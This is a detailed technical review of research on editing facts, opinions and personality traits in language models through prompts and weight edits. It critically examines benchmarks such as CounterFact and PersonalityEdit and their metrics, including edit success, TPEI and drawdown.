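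Combining scores from different settings also hides a failure in the test with distractors, which are unrelated edits placed between the new fact and the question. With 100 distractors, Llama-3-8B's neighbourhood score fell from 90.2 to 74.8, while its edits kept working. GPT-J's reported results, a neighbourhood score of 81.0 (down from 82.6) and efficacy of 99.9, suggest that distractors barely affected it, but no single setting achieved both. With one marker on each side, efficacy was 99.9 but the neighbourhood score was 70.3. With three, the neighbourhood score was 81.0 but efficacy was only 17.5, about the level of the unedited model. The neighbourhood score stayed high because the edit no longer worked, possibly because the text exceeded GPT-J's 2,048-token window. Youssef and colleagues didn't test IKE with distractors, so the two methods can't be compared on this test.

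Training the tokens for Qwen2.5-7B took about 15.5 hours, and the faster queries make up that time after roughly 398,000 questions. The training also requires access to the model's embeddings, which IKE doesn't need.

### Choosing demonstrations by reinforcement learning

On CounterFact, Wang and colleagues compared IKE with the two trained retrievers: DR-IKE, which rewards only successful edits, and MO-IKE, which also penalises failures on rewordings and neighbours. Each cell gives the scores for the edited question, its rewordings and its neighbours:

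| Model | IKE | DR-IKE | MO-IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.0 / 68.0 / 52.0 | 85.0 / 77.0 / 34.7 | 92.0 / 79.0 / 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0 / 81.3 / 60.0 | 74.7 / 88.3 / 42.3 | 80.1 / 90.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.7 / 94.7 / 46.3 | 99.3 / 96.0 / 30.0 | 98.3 / 94.3 / 53.0 |

DR-IKE makes more edits succeed but preserves fewer neighbouring facts. Nafee and colleagues had found the same trade-off in their own tests on Gemini-2.0-Flash, a commercial Google model they could access only through text prompts. DR-IKE raised edit success there from 69% to 91% but lowered retention of neighbouring facts from 57% to 46%. A much simpler change, keeping only the better-ranked half of the retain demonstrations, avoided this trade-off and improved all three scores on Llama-3.1-8B, from 76, 67 and 76 to 86, 71 and 78. IKE's fixed set apparently contains examples that lower its scores.

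MO-IKE improves on IKE nearly everywhere, but its penalties account for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed both penalties on Llama-3.2-3B, retention fell from 57.7 to 50.0, still above DR-IKE's 34.7. Most of the gain over DR-IKE therefore came from other changes, such as letting the retriever choose among all three types of demonstration and decide their order. Multiplying the penalty for damaged neighbours by 100 left retention unchanged at 57.7.

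The order of the demonstrations also seems to matter more than the 2023 results suggested. When Wang and colleagues shuffled them at random, edit success ranged from 77% to 91% and retention from 52% to 60%. Zheng and colleagues found that a random order lowered IKE's overall score on GPT-J by less than a point, but they report only one figure for random ordering, which doesn't show how much the results vary from one order to another.

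The Qwen3-4B row is the most useful for judging whether older results still hold, because the model dates from 2025. With plain IKE, it scores nearly perfectly on the edited question and its rewordings but still gets more than half of the neighbouring questions wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B on UniEdit, a collection of 311,000 edits covering many more kinds of knowledge. Every method did badly. IKE scored 39.3, 27.6 and 11.0, and MO-IKE scored 51.3, 28.3 and 14.3. Good results on CounterFact may therefore depend heavily on that dataset's regularity.

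These percentages cannot be compared with those for persuasion tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, Youssef and colleagues report an efficacy of 100 for IKE, while Nafee and colleagues report 75. Nafee and colleagues describe a success as the model giving the new answer, which is harder to achieve than making that answer more probable than the old one. Wang and colleagues define their scores by comparing the two probabilities, as in 2023, but their IKE figures are just as low, so their version of the IKE prompt probably differs as well. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable.

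Wang and colleagues call a retention rate of about 60% still relatively low and attribute it to the inherent limits of in-context learning. Their data don't establish this, because they don't report how often the unedited models answered the neighbouring questions correctly. The models may have got some of the missed questions wrong before the edit too. In the persuasion-token tests, where the unedited scores are available, a prompt edit preserved nearly all of them.

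### From facts to opinions

Every score in these tests compares two short answers, and opinions have no such pair to compare. The near-perfect efficacy scores are the least transferable to opinions, because the new fact contains the answer word for word and the model only has to repeat it. A model told to discuss a topic as an anxious person would has no sentence to repeat and must compose the opinion itself. The closest the factual tests come to this is a handful of texts that GPT-J wrote after IKE edits. Told that Edwin of Northumbria, a seventh-century king, was a Muslim, it wrote of his deep respect for the Prophet Muhammad. So an edited model can build on a new fact, at least in these examples, which Zheng and colleagues chose as illustrations and did not score.

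The neighbourhood score is no easier to apply to opinions. The question of Montesquieu's native language has a true answer, which a retain demonstration can include and a test can check. If someone edits a model's opinion of bananas, its opinion of oranges can only be compared with what it said before, which may vary from one sample to the next. The retain demonstrations, which did most to limit the side effects of factual edits, would have to teach the model to keep answers that nobody can look up. Zheng and colleagues limited their conclusions about IKE to factual knowledge and noted that they had not tried to edit even common sense.

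## Tests on opinions: what edited GPT-J and Llama-2 wrote

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of IKE on opinions in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-J and the chat versions of Llama-2 what they thought of people, places and other topics, and tried to make each answer show a chosen personality trait. After IKE edits, a classifier found the intended trait in about 72% of Llama-2's answers but only 39% of GPT-J's, compared with the 33% that guessing would give.

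### From two sentiments to three traits

The PersonalityEdit test set was developed from ConvSent, a task in which Mitchell and colleagues told a chatbot to be positive or negative about a topic such as bananas. ConvSent's 15,989 topics consist of 15,000 names from zsRE and 989 phrases that GPT-3 produced, such as "ghost hunting". Each topic has twenty prepared replies.

Mao and colleagues took their topics from the same pool. They kept those whose Wikipedia pages had more than 5,000 views, because language models tend to write better about popular subjects. From these they chose 2,000, with 1,600 for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing. They replaced ConvSent's two sentiments with three traits from the Big Five, a standard description of human personality. The traits were neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood), extraversion (sociability and a taste for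 excitement) and agreeableness (trust, generosity and cooperation).

Mao and colleagues left out the other two Big Five traits, openness and conscientiousness, after having GPT-4 write opinions on 30 topics for all five. Opinions meant to show some other trait often came across as conscientious too, and openness overlapped with agreeableness. PersonalityEdit therefore contains the traits that are easiest to tell apart in a short opinion, and success on it may not carry over to the two omitted traits.

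GPT-4 also wrote the opinions in the final set, nine per topic, with an average length of about 42 tokens. Mao and colleagues gave it narrower facets of each trait, such as depression for neuroticism or excitement-seeking for extraversion, to keep the traits from becoming just good and bad moods. For the French town of Arras, GPT-4 recommended a visit for the history and culture in the extraverted opinion, and wrote in the depressed one that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. The researchers checked the opinions on the first 200 topics by hand and trained a classifier on the ones they approved. They then used the classifier to filter the rest and checked some of what remained.

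The edits were meant to make models more consistent as well as more expressive. Asked about the band Coldplay, an unedited model might write that they are "alright" in one answer and that it is a huge fan in the next. But the measures of generated text all either score one answer at a time or compare an answer from before the edit with one from after it. None compares repeated answers from the edited model, so the results don't show whether its opinions became more consistent.

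### The opinion prompt

The prompt for an opinion edit opens with an instruction to show the target trait when discussing the edit topic and to leave opinions on other topics as they were. The demonstrations follow, and then the new topic:

```
Instruction
Target Personality: p₁   Edit Topic: t₁   Question: q₁   Answer: a₁
Target Personality: p₂   Edit Topic: t₂   Question: q₂   Answer: a₂
...
Target Personality: p    Edit Topic: t    Question: q    Answer:
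```

Mao and colleagues print an example with three demonstrations, one for each trait: an extraverted opinion of Arras, an agreeable one of Coldplay and a neurotic one of bread, which "just tastes bland" these days. A request for an extraverted opinion of the writer Susan Sontag follows. The bare-prompt edit is the same text without the demonstrations.

The demonstrations show the model what an opinion with a given trait looks like. They mix the traits, so a model that only continued in the tone of the last demonstration would write a gloomy opinion of Sontag.

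Mao and colleagues describe their adaptation of IKE as straightforward in-context learning. Their printed prompt also has no retain demonstrations, the part of IKE that did most to limit side effects on facts. Each demonstration pairs a question about its own edit topic with an answer that shows the requested trait, so the model is told to leave other topics alone only in the opening instruction.

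### Three ways to score the answers

Trait accuracy is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target trait. The classifier is RoBERTa-base, a small language model that Mao and colleagues trained on the GPT-4 opinions in PersonalityEdit. It labelled 97.75% of the benchmark's test opinions correctly, but GPT-4 wrote those opinions and an earlier classifier had screened them. GPT-J and Llama-2 write differently, so the classifier could make more mistakes on their text. It also assigns one of the three traits to every answer, even an answer that shows none of them.

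The Target Personality Edit Index (TPEI) uses the same classifier but measures how far the answer moved. It is the fall in cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the target trait:

TPEI = −( cross(p′ₑ, pₑ) − cross(p′_b, pₑ) )

Here pₑ is the target trait, and p′ₑ and p′_b are the predictions for the edited and unedited models' answers, respectively. Some copies of the formula misprint "cross" as "cos", which would give a successful edit a negative score because cosine similarity rises as two things get closer.

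With a single correct label, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. TPEI is then log qₑ − log q_b, where q is the probability of the target trait. If the classifier's probability for neuroticism rises from 0.1% to 2%, TPEI is about 3.0 with natural logarithms. The classifier still gives another trait a much higher probability, so the answer counts as a failure for trait accuracy.

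For the third measure, GPT-4 reads each answer and rates how well it fits a person described by certain adjectives, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). The score is the rating after the edit minus the rating before it. Mao and colleagues multiply these differences by 100, so IKE's 77.49 on the smallest Llama-2 is a gain of 0.77 points on the five-point scale.

The wording of the rating prompt makes some traits easy to satisfy. For neuroticism, the person need only have "one or more" of a list of adjectives that includes "anxious", "irritable" and "discontented", so a lukewarm review could qualify. The printed list for agreeableness includes "dishonest" next to "honest", which is probably a mistake. If the rating prompt also included "dishonest", the agreeableness ratings are less reliable.

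### Results for IKE, the bare prompt and MEND

The ratings in this table are in points on the five-point scale.

| Model and method | Trait accuracy (%) | TPEI | Gain in adjective rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 35.50 | 0.507 | 0.08 |
| GPT-J, bare prompt | 34.50 | 2.791 | −0.07 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 39.25 | 3.075 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, MEND | 29.82 | 0.207 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, bare prompt | 68.50 | 2.721 | 0.71 |
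| Llama-2-chat 7B, IKE | 72.00 | 3.154 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B, bare prompt | 67.00 | 2.588 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B, IKE | 71.00 | 3.032 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B, bare prompt | 60.49 | 1.930 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B, IKE | 71.50 | 3.276 | 0.65 |

SERAC is missing because its edited models did not write fluent text, and for MEND, Mao and colleagues scored only the coherent answers.

If the three target traits come up equally often, guessing and leaving the model unedited both give a trait accuracy of 33.3%, whatever the model's usual tone. For example, if the classifier labels an unedited opinion of Coldplay as extraverted, that opinion counts as correct when the target is extraversion and wrong for the other two targets.

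On Llama-2, IKE is clearly above this level at every size. On GPT-J the result is much less certain, and Mao and colleagues don't state how many answers they scored. For a proportion p and n independent judgements, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.3925, the interval runs from about 32.5% to 46.0% if there were 200 judgements, which would fit one answer per test topic, and from 34.5% to 44.0% if there were 400. Chance falls inside the first interval and just outside the second.

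The reported 39.25% fits a sample of 400 answers better than one of 200, because 39.25% of 400 is exactly 157, whereas 39.25% of 200 is 78.5. But there are only 200 test topics, so 400 answers would probably mean two per topic. Two opinions on the same topic are likely to be similar, so the true interval would be wider than the formula gives. At best, IKE had a small effect on the opinions GPT-J expressed.

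The bare prompt had no visible effect on GPT-J. Its trait accuracy was at chance, and GPT-4 judged its answers slightly less like the target trait than before the edit. GPT-J could repeat a new fact from its prompt but could not express an opinion to match a trait named there.

With IKE, GPT-J has a TPEI of 3.075, almost the same as Llama-2 7B's 3.154, although its trait accuracy is only 39%, compared with 72% for Llama-2 7B. Perhaps the classifier gave the wrong trait a very high probability before the edit and a fairly high one afterwards, which would raise TPEI a lot. The two measures also moved in opposite directions when Mao and colleagues scored MEND at several stages of its training. Between 500 and 2,000 steps on Llama-2 7B, TPEI doubled from 34.7 to 69.8 (evidently on a different scale from the main results), while trait accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.5%. A high TPEI is therefore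 poor evidence that an edited answer shows the target trait.

### Whether larger models need the demonstrations less

Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap between IKE and the bare prompt narrows as models grow, in line with scaling laws, which describe how models change regularly with size. Only some of their measures show this. The table below gives IKE's score minus the bare prompt's.

| Model | Trait accuracy (percentage points) | TPEI | Adjective rating (points) |
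|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 4.8 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 4.0 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 11.0 | 1.35 | 0.01 |

On adjective ratings, the gap shrinks, but nearly all of the change is between GPT-J and the smallest Llama-2, which are almost the same size. Within the Llama-2 family, demonstrations have at most a tiny advantage on these ratings at any size, and a slight disadvantage at 13B.

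The gap in trait accuracy between IKE and the bare prompt widens from 3.5 points at 7B to 11.0 at 70B. IKE stays at 71% or 72%, so the gap widens because the bare prompt gets worse. With 400 independent answers per method, a difference of about 6 points could arise by chance, so the gaps at 7B and 13B are weak evidence. The 70B gap probably reflects a real difference in the answers the classifier scored.

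The demonstrations may improve the classifier's scores but not GPT-4's because they resemble the classifier's training data. Mao and colleagues trained the classifier on the opinions in PersonalityEdit, which have the same form and style as the demonstrations. A model that picks up this phrasing could score better with the classifier without showing any more of the trait to another reader. Mao and colleagues didn't test this, though they could have used demonstrations in a different style or a classifier trained on other text.

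### Whether alignment explains Llama-2's results

Both prompt methods worked far better on Llama-2 than on GPT-J. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment, the further training that makes a chat model follow instructions and behave acceptably. They contrast the chat models with "their unaligned counterparts".

Comparing GPT-J with Llama-2 doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the models also differ in developer, year and training data, and any of these differences could affect the results. Meta also released Llama-2 without the chat training, and giving the same prompts to both 7B versions would have been a much better test.

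The explanation is still plausible. The bare-prompt edit is an instruction, and GPT-J had no training in following instructions. That would account for its chance-level score. It would also explain why demonstrations helped it more on the adjective ratings, since a model that only continues text can follow the pattern in a worked example. But the experiment can't rule out that Llama-2 was simply a better language model.

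### What the edited opinions looked like

Of the three traits, agreeableness had the highest trait accuracy with IKE on Llama-2 7B, and extraversion had the lowest. The classifier labeled most of the failed answers extraverted or neurotic. It also labeled most opinions from unedited models that way, and rarely labeled them agreeable. IKE therefore did best on the trait that the models showed least by default. This is good evidence that the edits changed the text, because the model's usual tone would have produced the opposite pattern.

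Agreeable opinions may also be easy to imitate. In the demonstration about Coldplay, the writer appreciates the band's efforts to raise awareness of social and environmental issues. A model could reuse that formula for almost any public figure.

Mao and colleagues noticed that models edited to express neurotic opinions repeatedly used the phrases "I'm just not..." and "is just so...". One answer calls Matisse's art "just so... basic", and another calls the Russian region of Krasnoyarsk Krai "just so... meh". Both opinions are mildly negative but express little anxiety or anger. Mao and colleagues had introduced facets to get beyond the positive and negative opinions of ConvSent, but here the edited models seem to have produced merely negative ones.

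Mao and colleagues' illustrated example of a successful edit has a similar weakness. They asked GPT-J about Justin Bieber before and after an IKE edit towards neuroticism. The first answer leaned towards agreeableness. In the second, GPT-J wrote that Bieber's music may sound a bit down and that many people are more successful than he is. Mao and colleagues read the first remark as a sign of depression and the second as a sign of anger, but another reader might see ordinary criticism. The example is also not typical of IKE edits on GPT-J, whose trait accuracy with the method was 39%.

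Mao and colleagues also describe a failed edit of GPT-J, apparently with MEND. Before the edit, the model wrote that it loved Santa Monica and its beach, pier and people. After the edit, which was meant to make it express neuroticism, it called Santa Monica a beautiful city with a lot of history and culture. They found that most outputs similarly kept the same type of personality as before, and they describe the trait predictions as close to random choice.

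In other examples, a change in trait may not be a change of opinion. Before an edit towards extraversion, a model called the German city of Friedrichshafen "lovely" and recommended it. Afterwards, it called the city "a fantastic destination!" and promised scenic views and exciting events. Human and GPT-4 ratings both rose from 3 to 5, the highest score, but the model recommended the city both times. Trait accuracy measures how a model expresses an opinion, so it can be high even if the model takes the same side as before. Testing whether the model changed sides would also require scoring its position on each topic, which is closer to what ConvSent does.

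Mao and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings against human ones on 30 pairs of answers from before and after an edit. On average, the human ratings for the target trait rose by 1.17 points and GPT-4's by 0.63. GPT-4 tended to give a 3 to answers that clearly fitted or contradicted the trait, which people rated 5 or 1. If it also did this when rating the main results, the gains of 0.6 to 0.8 points for prompt edits on Llama-2 are underestimates.

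Thirty pairs are too few to settle the size of the effect, and the printed examples contain an arithmetic error. For an edit towards neuroticism about the football club Shakhtar Donetsk, the human rating rose from 2 to 4, but the printed difference is 3. If that error went into the average, it added about 0.03, too little to matter. In the same example, the model said it was "a huge fan" of the club before the edit, and afterwards said it had no real opinion and no enthusiasm. GPT-4 and the human rater each gave the second answer a 4 for neuroticism, though many readers would call it indifferent.

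### ConvSent on newer models

Later tests on ConvSent look less favourable to prompting. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports results for 800 ConvSent edits on Llama-2-chat 7B, which had reached 68.5% trait accuracy with a bare prompt on PersonalityEdit. On ConvSent, a bare prompt that put "Imagine that" before the new information scored 52.78 out of 100 for edit success. A model with no preference between positive and negative replies would score about 50. SERAC, which was almost perfect on the tiny BlenderBot, had the highest score of any editing method, 62.75.

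These scores are compatible with the results on PersonalityEdit, because edit success compares the probabilities of prepared replies and doesn't measure what the model would write. The prompts also differ. Mao and colleagues told the model directly to show a trait, whereas the prompt here used "Imagine that", which suits a new fact but is an odd way to ask for a negative opinion of bananas. The study also measured the fluency of the generated text, and the bare prompt scored highest of the eight methods, with 621 compared to 458 for SERAC and 379 for MEND.

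*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives IKE's success rate on ConvSent with Qwen3-14B, a model from 2025, as 42.00% with 1,000 edits and 30.21% with 10,000. The paper calls these rates "projected", so they may be estimates rather than measurements. If accurate, they suggest that IKE still works poorly with many edits on a much newer model, but they are weak evidence either way.

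### PALETTE and the case against prompting

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing*, criticize both kinds of method that Mao and colleagues tested. They argue that prompts can't reliably overcome a model's built-in leanings, such as a habit of answering with empathy when asked for logic. They also argue that editors such as MEND and SERAC tend to overfit when used to edit personality, which makes the text less natural.

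Hwang and colleagues' own method, PALETTE, edits a model's weights as if its personality were a set of facts about itself. It uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four either-or preferences, such as thinking or feeling. One item asks whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive. If the model continues "I usually feel more persuaded by" with "emotionally", PALETTE changes the next word to "factual", just as a factual edit would change which sport the model says LeBron James plays. Hwang and colleagues use twelve such items. They make the edits with r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, or with MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers.

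Two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B, then replied to remarks from a collection of emotional conversations, and GPT-4o judged how many replies showed the target preference. In one case, 36.5% of the unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies showed a preference for thinking. A prompt asking for that preference lowered the share to 30.5%, while PALETTE with r-ROME raised it to 62.0%.

The other results support a weaker conclusion than the one Hwang and colleagues draw. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, PALETTE with r-ROME beat the prompt on five of the eight preferences, one of them by only 0.3 points. On Mistral-7B, the prompt won on all eight, often by a wide margin. On the intuition preference, for example, the prompt reached 82.3% and PALETTE 40.3%. So the resistance to prompting that they describe was mainly a problem for the smaller model. Combining the prompt with the r-ROME edit gave the best results,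 beating the prompt alone on every preference in both models, though four of the eight gains on Mistral-7B were under one percentage point.

Hwang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between replies from the edited and unedited models. With r-ROME on Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-4o chose the edited model's reply in 76% of comparisons for thinking but 46% for perceiving, where 50% would mean no difference. Four people judged 50 pairs for each preference, and their choices broadly agreed with GPT-4o's. The comparison did not include prompted models, so it shows that PALETTE can change a model's replies but not that it does so better than a prompt.

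PALETTE also has a broader goal than PersonalityEdit. It is meant to change how a model replies to everything, while PersonalityEdit calls for a trait on one topic and the usual opinions on the rest. An edit meant to apply everywhere can't fail by spreading too far, so PALETTE's results show more about how strongly a prompt can shape what a model writes, and much less about whether an edit can change one opinion without affecting others. The method closest to IKE in these experiments was a prompt with a few worked examples on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its gains were small and uneven.

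## Tests on opinions: likelihood scores and effects on other topics

Mao and colleagues also scored their edits without generating text, by computing the probability each model gave to the opinions GPT-4 wrote for PersonalityEdit. On this score, called edit success, IKE did slightly worse than the average expected from an editor that changes nothing, even though most of Llama-2's generated answers showed the target trait. A second score, drawdown, measures how much an edit disturbs the model's answers on other topics, and is the only evidence about such side effects in these experiments.

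### How edit success works

Let y₊ be a prepared opinion on the edited topic that shows the target trait, and y₋ one that shows a wrong trait. For any text y, l_e(y) is the average log-probability per token under the edited model, and l_b(y) is the same average under the unedited (base) model. Both are negative numbers, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. Edit success multiplies two terms:

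```
trait term   = σ( l_e(y₊) − l_e(y₋) )
topic term   = min{ 1, exp( l_e(y₊) − l_b(y₊) ) }
edit success = trait term × topic term
```

This is the ConvSent score with traits in place of sentiments, so a trait term above 0.5 favours the target trait. The topic term is capped at 1, so it does not rise when the target opinion becomes more probable than before.

Mao and colleagues print vertical bars around the difference in the trait term, but they almost certainly mean ordinary brackets. They write that they follow the original formula from Mitchell and colleagues, which has brackets there. If the bars had their usual meaning of absolute value, an edit that favoured the wrong trait would score as well as one that favoured the right trait.

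Suppose the edited model gives the target opinion an average of −2.0 and the wrong opinion −2.3, and the unedited model gave the target opinion −1.9. The trait term is then σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the topic term is exp(−0.1) = 0.905, so edit success is 0.574 × 0.905 = 0.52.

A score this close to 0.5 can still reflect a strong preference. Opinions in the test set average about 41 tokens, and at that length a gap of 0.3 per token makes the target opinion more than 200,000 times as probable as an equally long wrong one. A trait term of 0.9 would require a gap of 2.2 per token. Two opinions of Coldplay share many ordinary words, so a gap that wide is unlikely unless someone trains the model to produce it. Mitchell and colleagues trained their editors that way for ConvSent, raising the probability of replies with the right sentiment and lowering that of replies with the wrong one. SERAC's score of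 0.991 on ConvSent corresponds to a gap of about 4.7 per token.

### Scoring below an editor that does nothing

If an editor does nothing, l_e equals l_b and the topic term is 1, so edit success equals the trait term. Suppose the unedited model gives an extraverted opinion a log-probability of −1.9 and a neurotic one −2.2. The score is σ(0.3) = 0.574 when extraversion is the target and σ(−0.3) = 0.426 when neuroticism is. These average 0.5, because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1 for any gap d. Three traits give six ordered pairs of target and wrong trait, and the average is still 0.5 if each pair counts equally. Mao and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two wrong traits, but averaging their log-probabilities first would change the result by less than 0.01 for gaps of this size.

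They print the scores multiplied by 100, so the mark for doing nothing is 50:

| Model | SERAC | MEND | IKE | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 64.09 | 55.49 | 47.42 | 38.43 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 51.74 | 48.61 | 45.75 | 35.33 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 52.28 | not run | 46.15 | 37.88 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | not run | not run | 45.47 | 45.45 |

Every prompt edit scores below 50, but 50 is only a calculated score for the unedited models, and Mao and colleagues don't report their actual scores. Results on ConvSent suggest that these could be somewhat lower. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, four weight editors scored between 44.75 and 49.50 with a drawdown of 0.00, which suggests that they barely changed the model. The safer reading is therefore that IKE brought no gain in edit success, not that it made Llama-2's opinions worse.

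The topic term probably explains this result, even though the classifier found the target trait in about 72% of the answers. In the worked example, suppose the unedited model gave the wrong opinion −2.0. Its gap in favour of the target was then only 0.1, and its score was σ(0.1) = 0.525. The edit tripled the gap to 0.3 but lowered the score slightly, to 0.520, because it also made the target opinion a little less probable. If the edit had lowered both opinions by another 0.3 per token, the score would have been 0.385, about what the bare prompt got on GPT-J.

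A prompt could easily have this effect. GPT-4 wrote the prepared opinions, and a model can sound neurotic in many other ways. Once the prompt has made Llama-2 likely to call Matisse "just so... basic", less probability is left for GPT-4's sentences, including the neurotic ones. This is an inference, because Mao and colleagues report only the product of the two terms. Reporting the terms separately would show whether IKE failed to make the target trait more likely or made the model express it in different words.

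Measured by edit success, demonstrations help the largest model least. IKE leads the bare prompt by 8 to 10 points on the three smaller models and by 0.02 at 70B. This fits Mao and colleagues' conclusion that the gap narrows with size, but in trait accuracy the gap is widest at 70B.

### High scores for broken text

SERAC had the highest edit success on every model Mao and colleagues tested it on, but it did not produce fluent text on any of them. They attribute this to the small separate model that writes SERAC's edited answers, which struggled to finish its sentences. In SERAC's original test on BlenderBot, the separate model was about as large as the chatbot, so using it to write the answers reduced their quality little. GPT-J and the Llama-2 models are far larger than BlenderBot, so with them the edited answers come from a much weaker model than the one being edited.

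MEND on Llama-2 7B scored 48.61, nearly three points above IKE. But when asked about the Dutch football club Roda JC Kerkrade, the edited model produced "sentiment? Bach sentiment is", and its answer about the rock band Ratt was a string of letters and question marks. Mao and colleagues removed the incoherent answers before calculating trait accuracy, which was still only 29.8%, below chance. They don't report how many answers they removed, but counting those as failures would have lowered the figure further.

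The clearest case is in their tests of MEND at several stages of training on the same model:

| Training steps | Edit success | Trait accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.49 | 34.0 |
| 1,000 | 62.02 | 29.5 |
| 1,500 | 56.59 | 28.0 |
| 2,000 | 53.60 | 26.5 |

At 1,000 steps, MEND's edit success was ten points higher than SERAC's main result on this model. But MEND's trait accuracy was below chance, and GPT-4 rated the answers as fitting the target trait less well than before the edit.

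To score a prepared opinion, the experimenter feeds the model GPT-4's text token by token and records the probability it gives each next token, so the model always continues from well-formed text. When the model writes its own text, each token it picks becomes part of its input. One bad choice makes the next more likely, and the model can start producing gibberish, which the likelihood scores don't detect.

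Mitchell and colleagues suggest interpreting edit success, very roughly, as the likelihood that the edited model gives an on-topic answer with the desired sentiment. The MEND results are inconsistent with that interpretation.

### Which measure to trust

Mao and colleagues trust the generated text more than edit success, because MEND and SERAC train on much the same quantity that edit success measures. Good scores may therefore show only that the methods met their training objective. The researchers recommend keeping the training objective separate from the evaluation measure, and note that their three text-based measures show a consistent trend across models for IKE and the bare prompt.

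The first argument is strong for MEND and SERAC. It doesn't apply to IKE, which has no training objective to overfit and has the opposite problem of scoring low while producing good text. The argument from consistency is weaker. Trait accuracy and TPEI come from the same classifier, so their agreement is weak evidence. On the 13B model, the bare prompt also did slightly better than IKE on the adjective ratings but worse on the classifier's measures.

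The classifier may also overrate IKE's answers, because the demonstrations resemble the classifier's training data. This is untested, and it can't explain most of the result, because the bare prompt has no demonstrations and still reached between 60% and 69% on Llama-2. At most, it casts doubt on IKE's lead over the bare prompt.

On balance, the generated text is better evidence than edit success of what a user would see. Edit success is still useful for measuring whether an edit makes particular sentences more probable, which is a narrower question.

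Researchers who edit facts have also disagreed about whether to test likelihoods or the model's output. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) says the widely used test of success compares the likelihoods of the old and new answers. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer and not the old one. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* checks the model's output in several of its factual tests, on the grounds that a higher probability for the wanted answer doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It still uses Mitchell and colleagues' likelihood score for ConvSent.

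### Drawdown: how far other answers move

Drawdown compares the edited and unedited models on topics outside the edit. Let x′ be a question about another topic, and let f_b and f_e be the probabilities that the unedited and edited models give to every possible next token. Then

```
drawdown = average over other topics of KL( f_b(· | x′) ‖ f_e(· | x′) )

KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) ),   summed over all tokens w
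```

The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they differ more. Suppose the unedited model splits its probability evenly between two tokens. If the edit changes the split to 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.020, and if it changes the split to 75 to 25, the divergence is 0.144.

Mao and colleagues appear to print drawdown multiplied by 100, as they do edit success. Lower is better:

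| Model | SERAC | MEND | IKE | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.41 | 1.11 | 2.74 | 12.23 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.22 | 0.79 | 14.11 | 23.83 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.37 | not run | 7.31 | 15.03 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | not run | not run | 10.34 | 22.04 |

On that scale, IKE's 14.11 is about equal to a shift from an even split to 75 to 25, and the bare prompt's 23.83 to a shift to 81 to 19. These are large shifts on topics that the edit should not have affected. Demonstrations reduced them by two fifths to four fifths, depending on the model, but IKE's drawdown on Llama-2 7B was still almost 18 times MEND's.

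An editor that does nothing scores a perfect 0 on drawdown, so a low drawdown doesn't show that an edit worked. GPT-J's drawdown with IKE was 2.74, but its trait accuracy was 39%, so the edit barely worked. But side effects don't simply grow with the strength of the edit. The bare prompt moved GPT-J's answers on other topics by 12.23 while leaving trait accuracy on the edited topic at chance.

SERAC's low drawdown is unsurprising, because its classifier sends questions about other topics to the unedited model. Mitchell and colleagues tried the same classifier with a bare prompt on BlenderBot, adding the instruction only when the question matched the edited topic. Drawdown was 0, although the edits themselves did no better than chance. Much of the drawdown from prompt edits therefore probably comes from leaving the added text in place for unrelated questions. The external memory that Zheng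 and colleagues proposed for IKE would address this if the retriever could tell the topics apart.

Drawdown also measures only the amount of change. A model that now calls bread "nice" instead of "good" could have the same score as one that now criticizes bread. *Learning to Edit* (2024), which trains models to apply edits placed in their prompts, gives some reason to expect the milder change. On Llama-2, its method was 6.71% worse than MEND at preserving unrelated factual answers. The paper suggests that the editing prompt slightly disturbs the output, and reports that the differences were often minor changes in wording.

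The PersonalityEdit results don't show which kind of change occurred, because trait accuracy, TPEI and the adjective ratings cover only the edited topic. Mao and colleagues warn that edit success and drawdown may not be reliable for opinions. To count as an edit, a change must also leave other opinions alone, and without drawdown their experiments contain no evidence on whether IKE does this.

### Why IKE looked more specific on facts

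On facts, IKE lowered GPT-J's neighbourhood score only from 83.2 to 77.0, which seems much better than its results on opinions. Part of the contrast comes from the measures. The neighbourhood score only checks which of two answers is more probable, so it can miss changes to other tokens. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and found that the edit also made words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", more likely. They added a KL divergence over all tokens to the usual scores to catch such changes.

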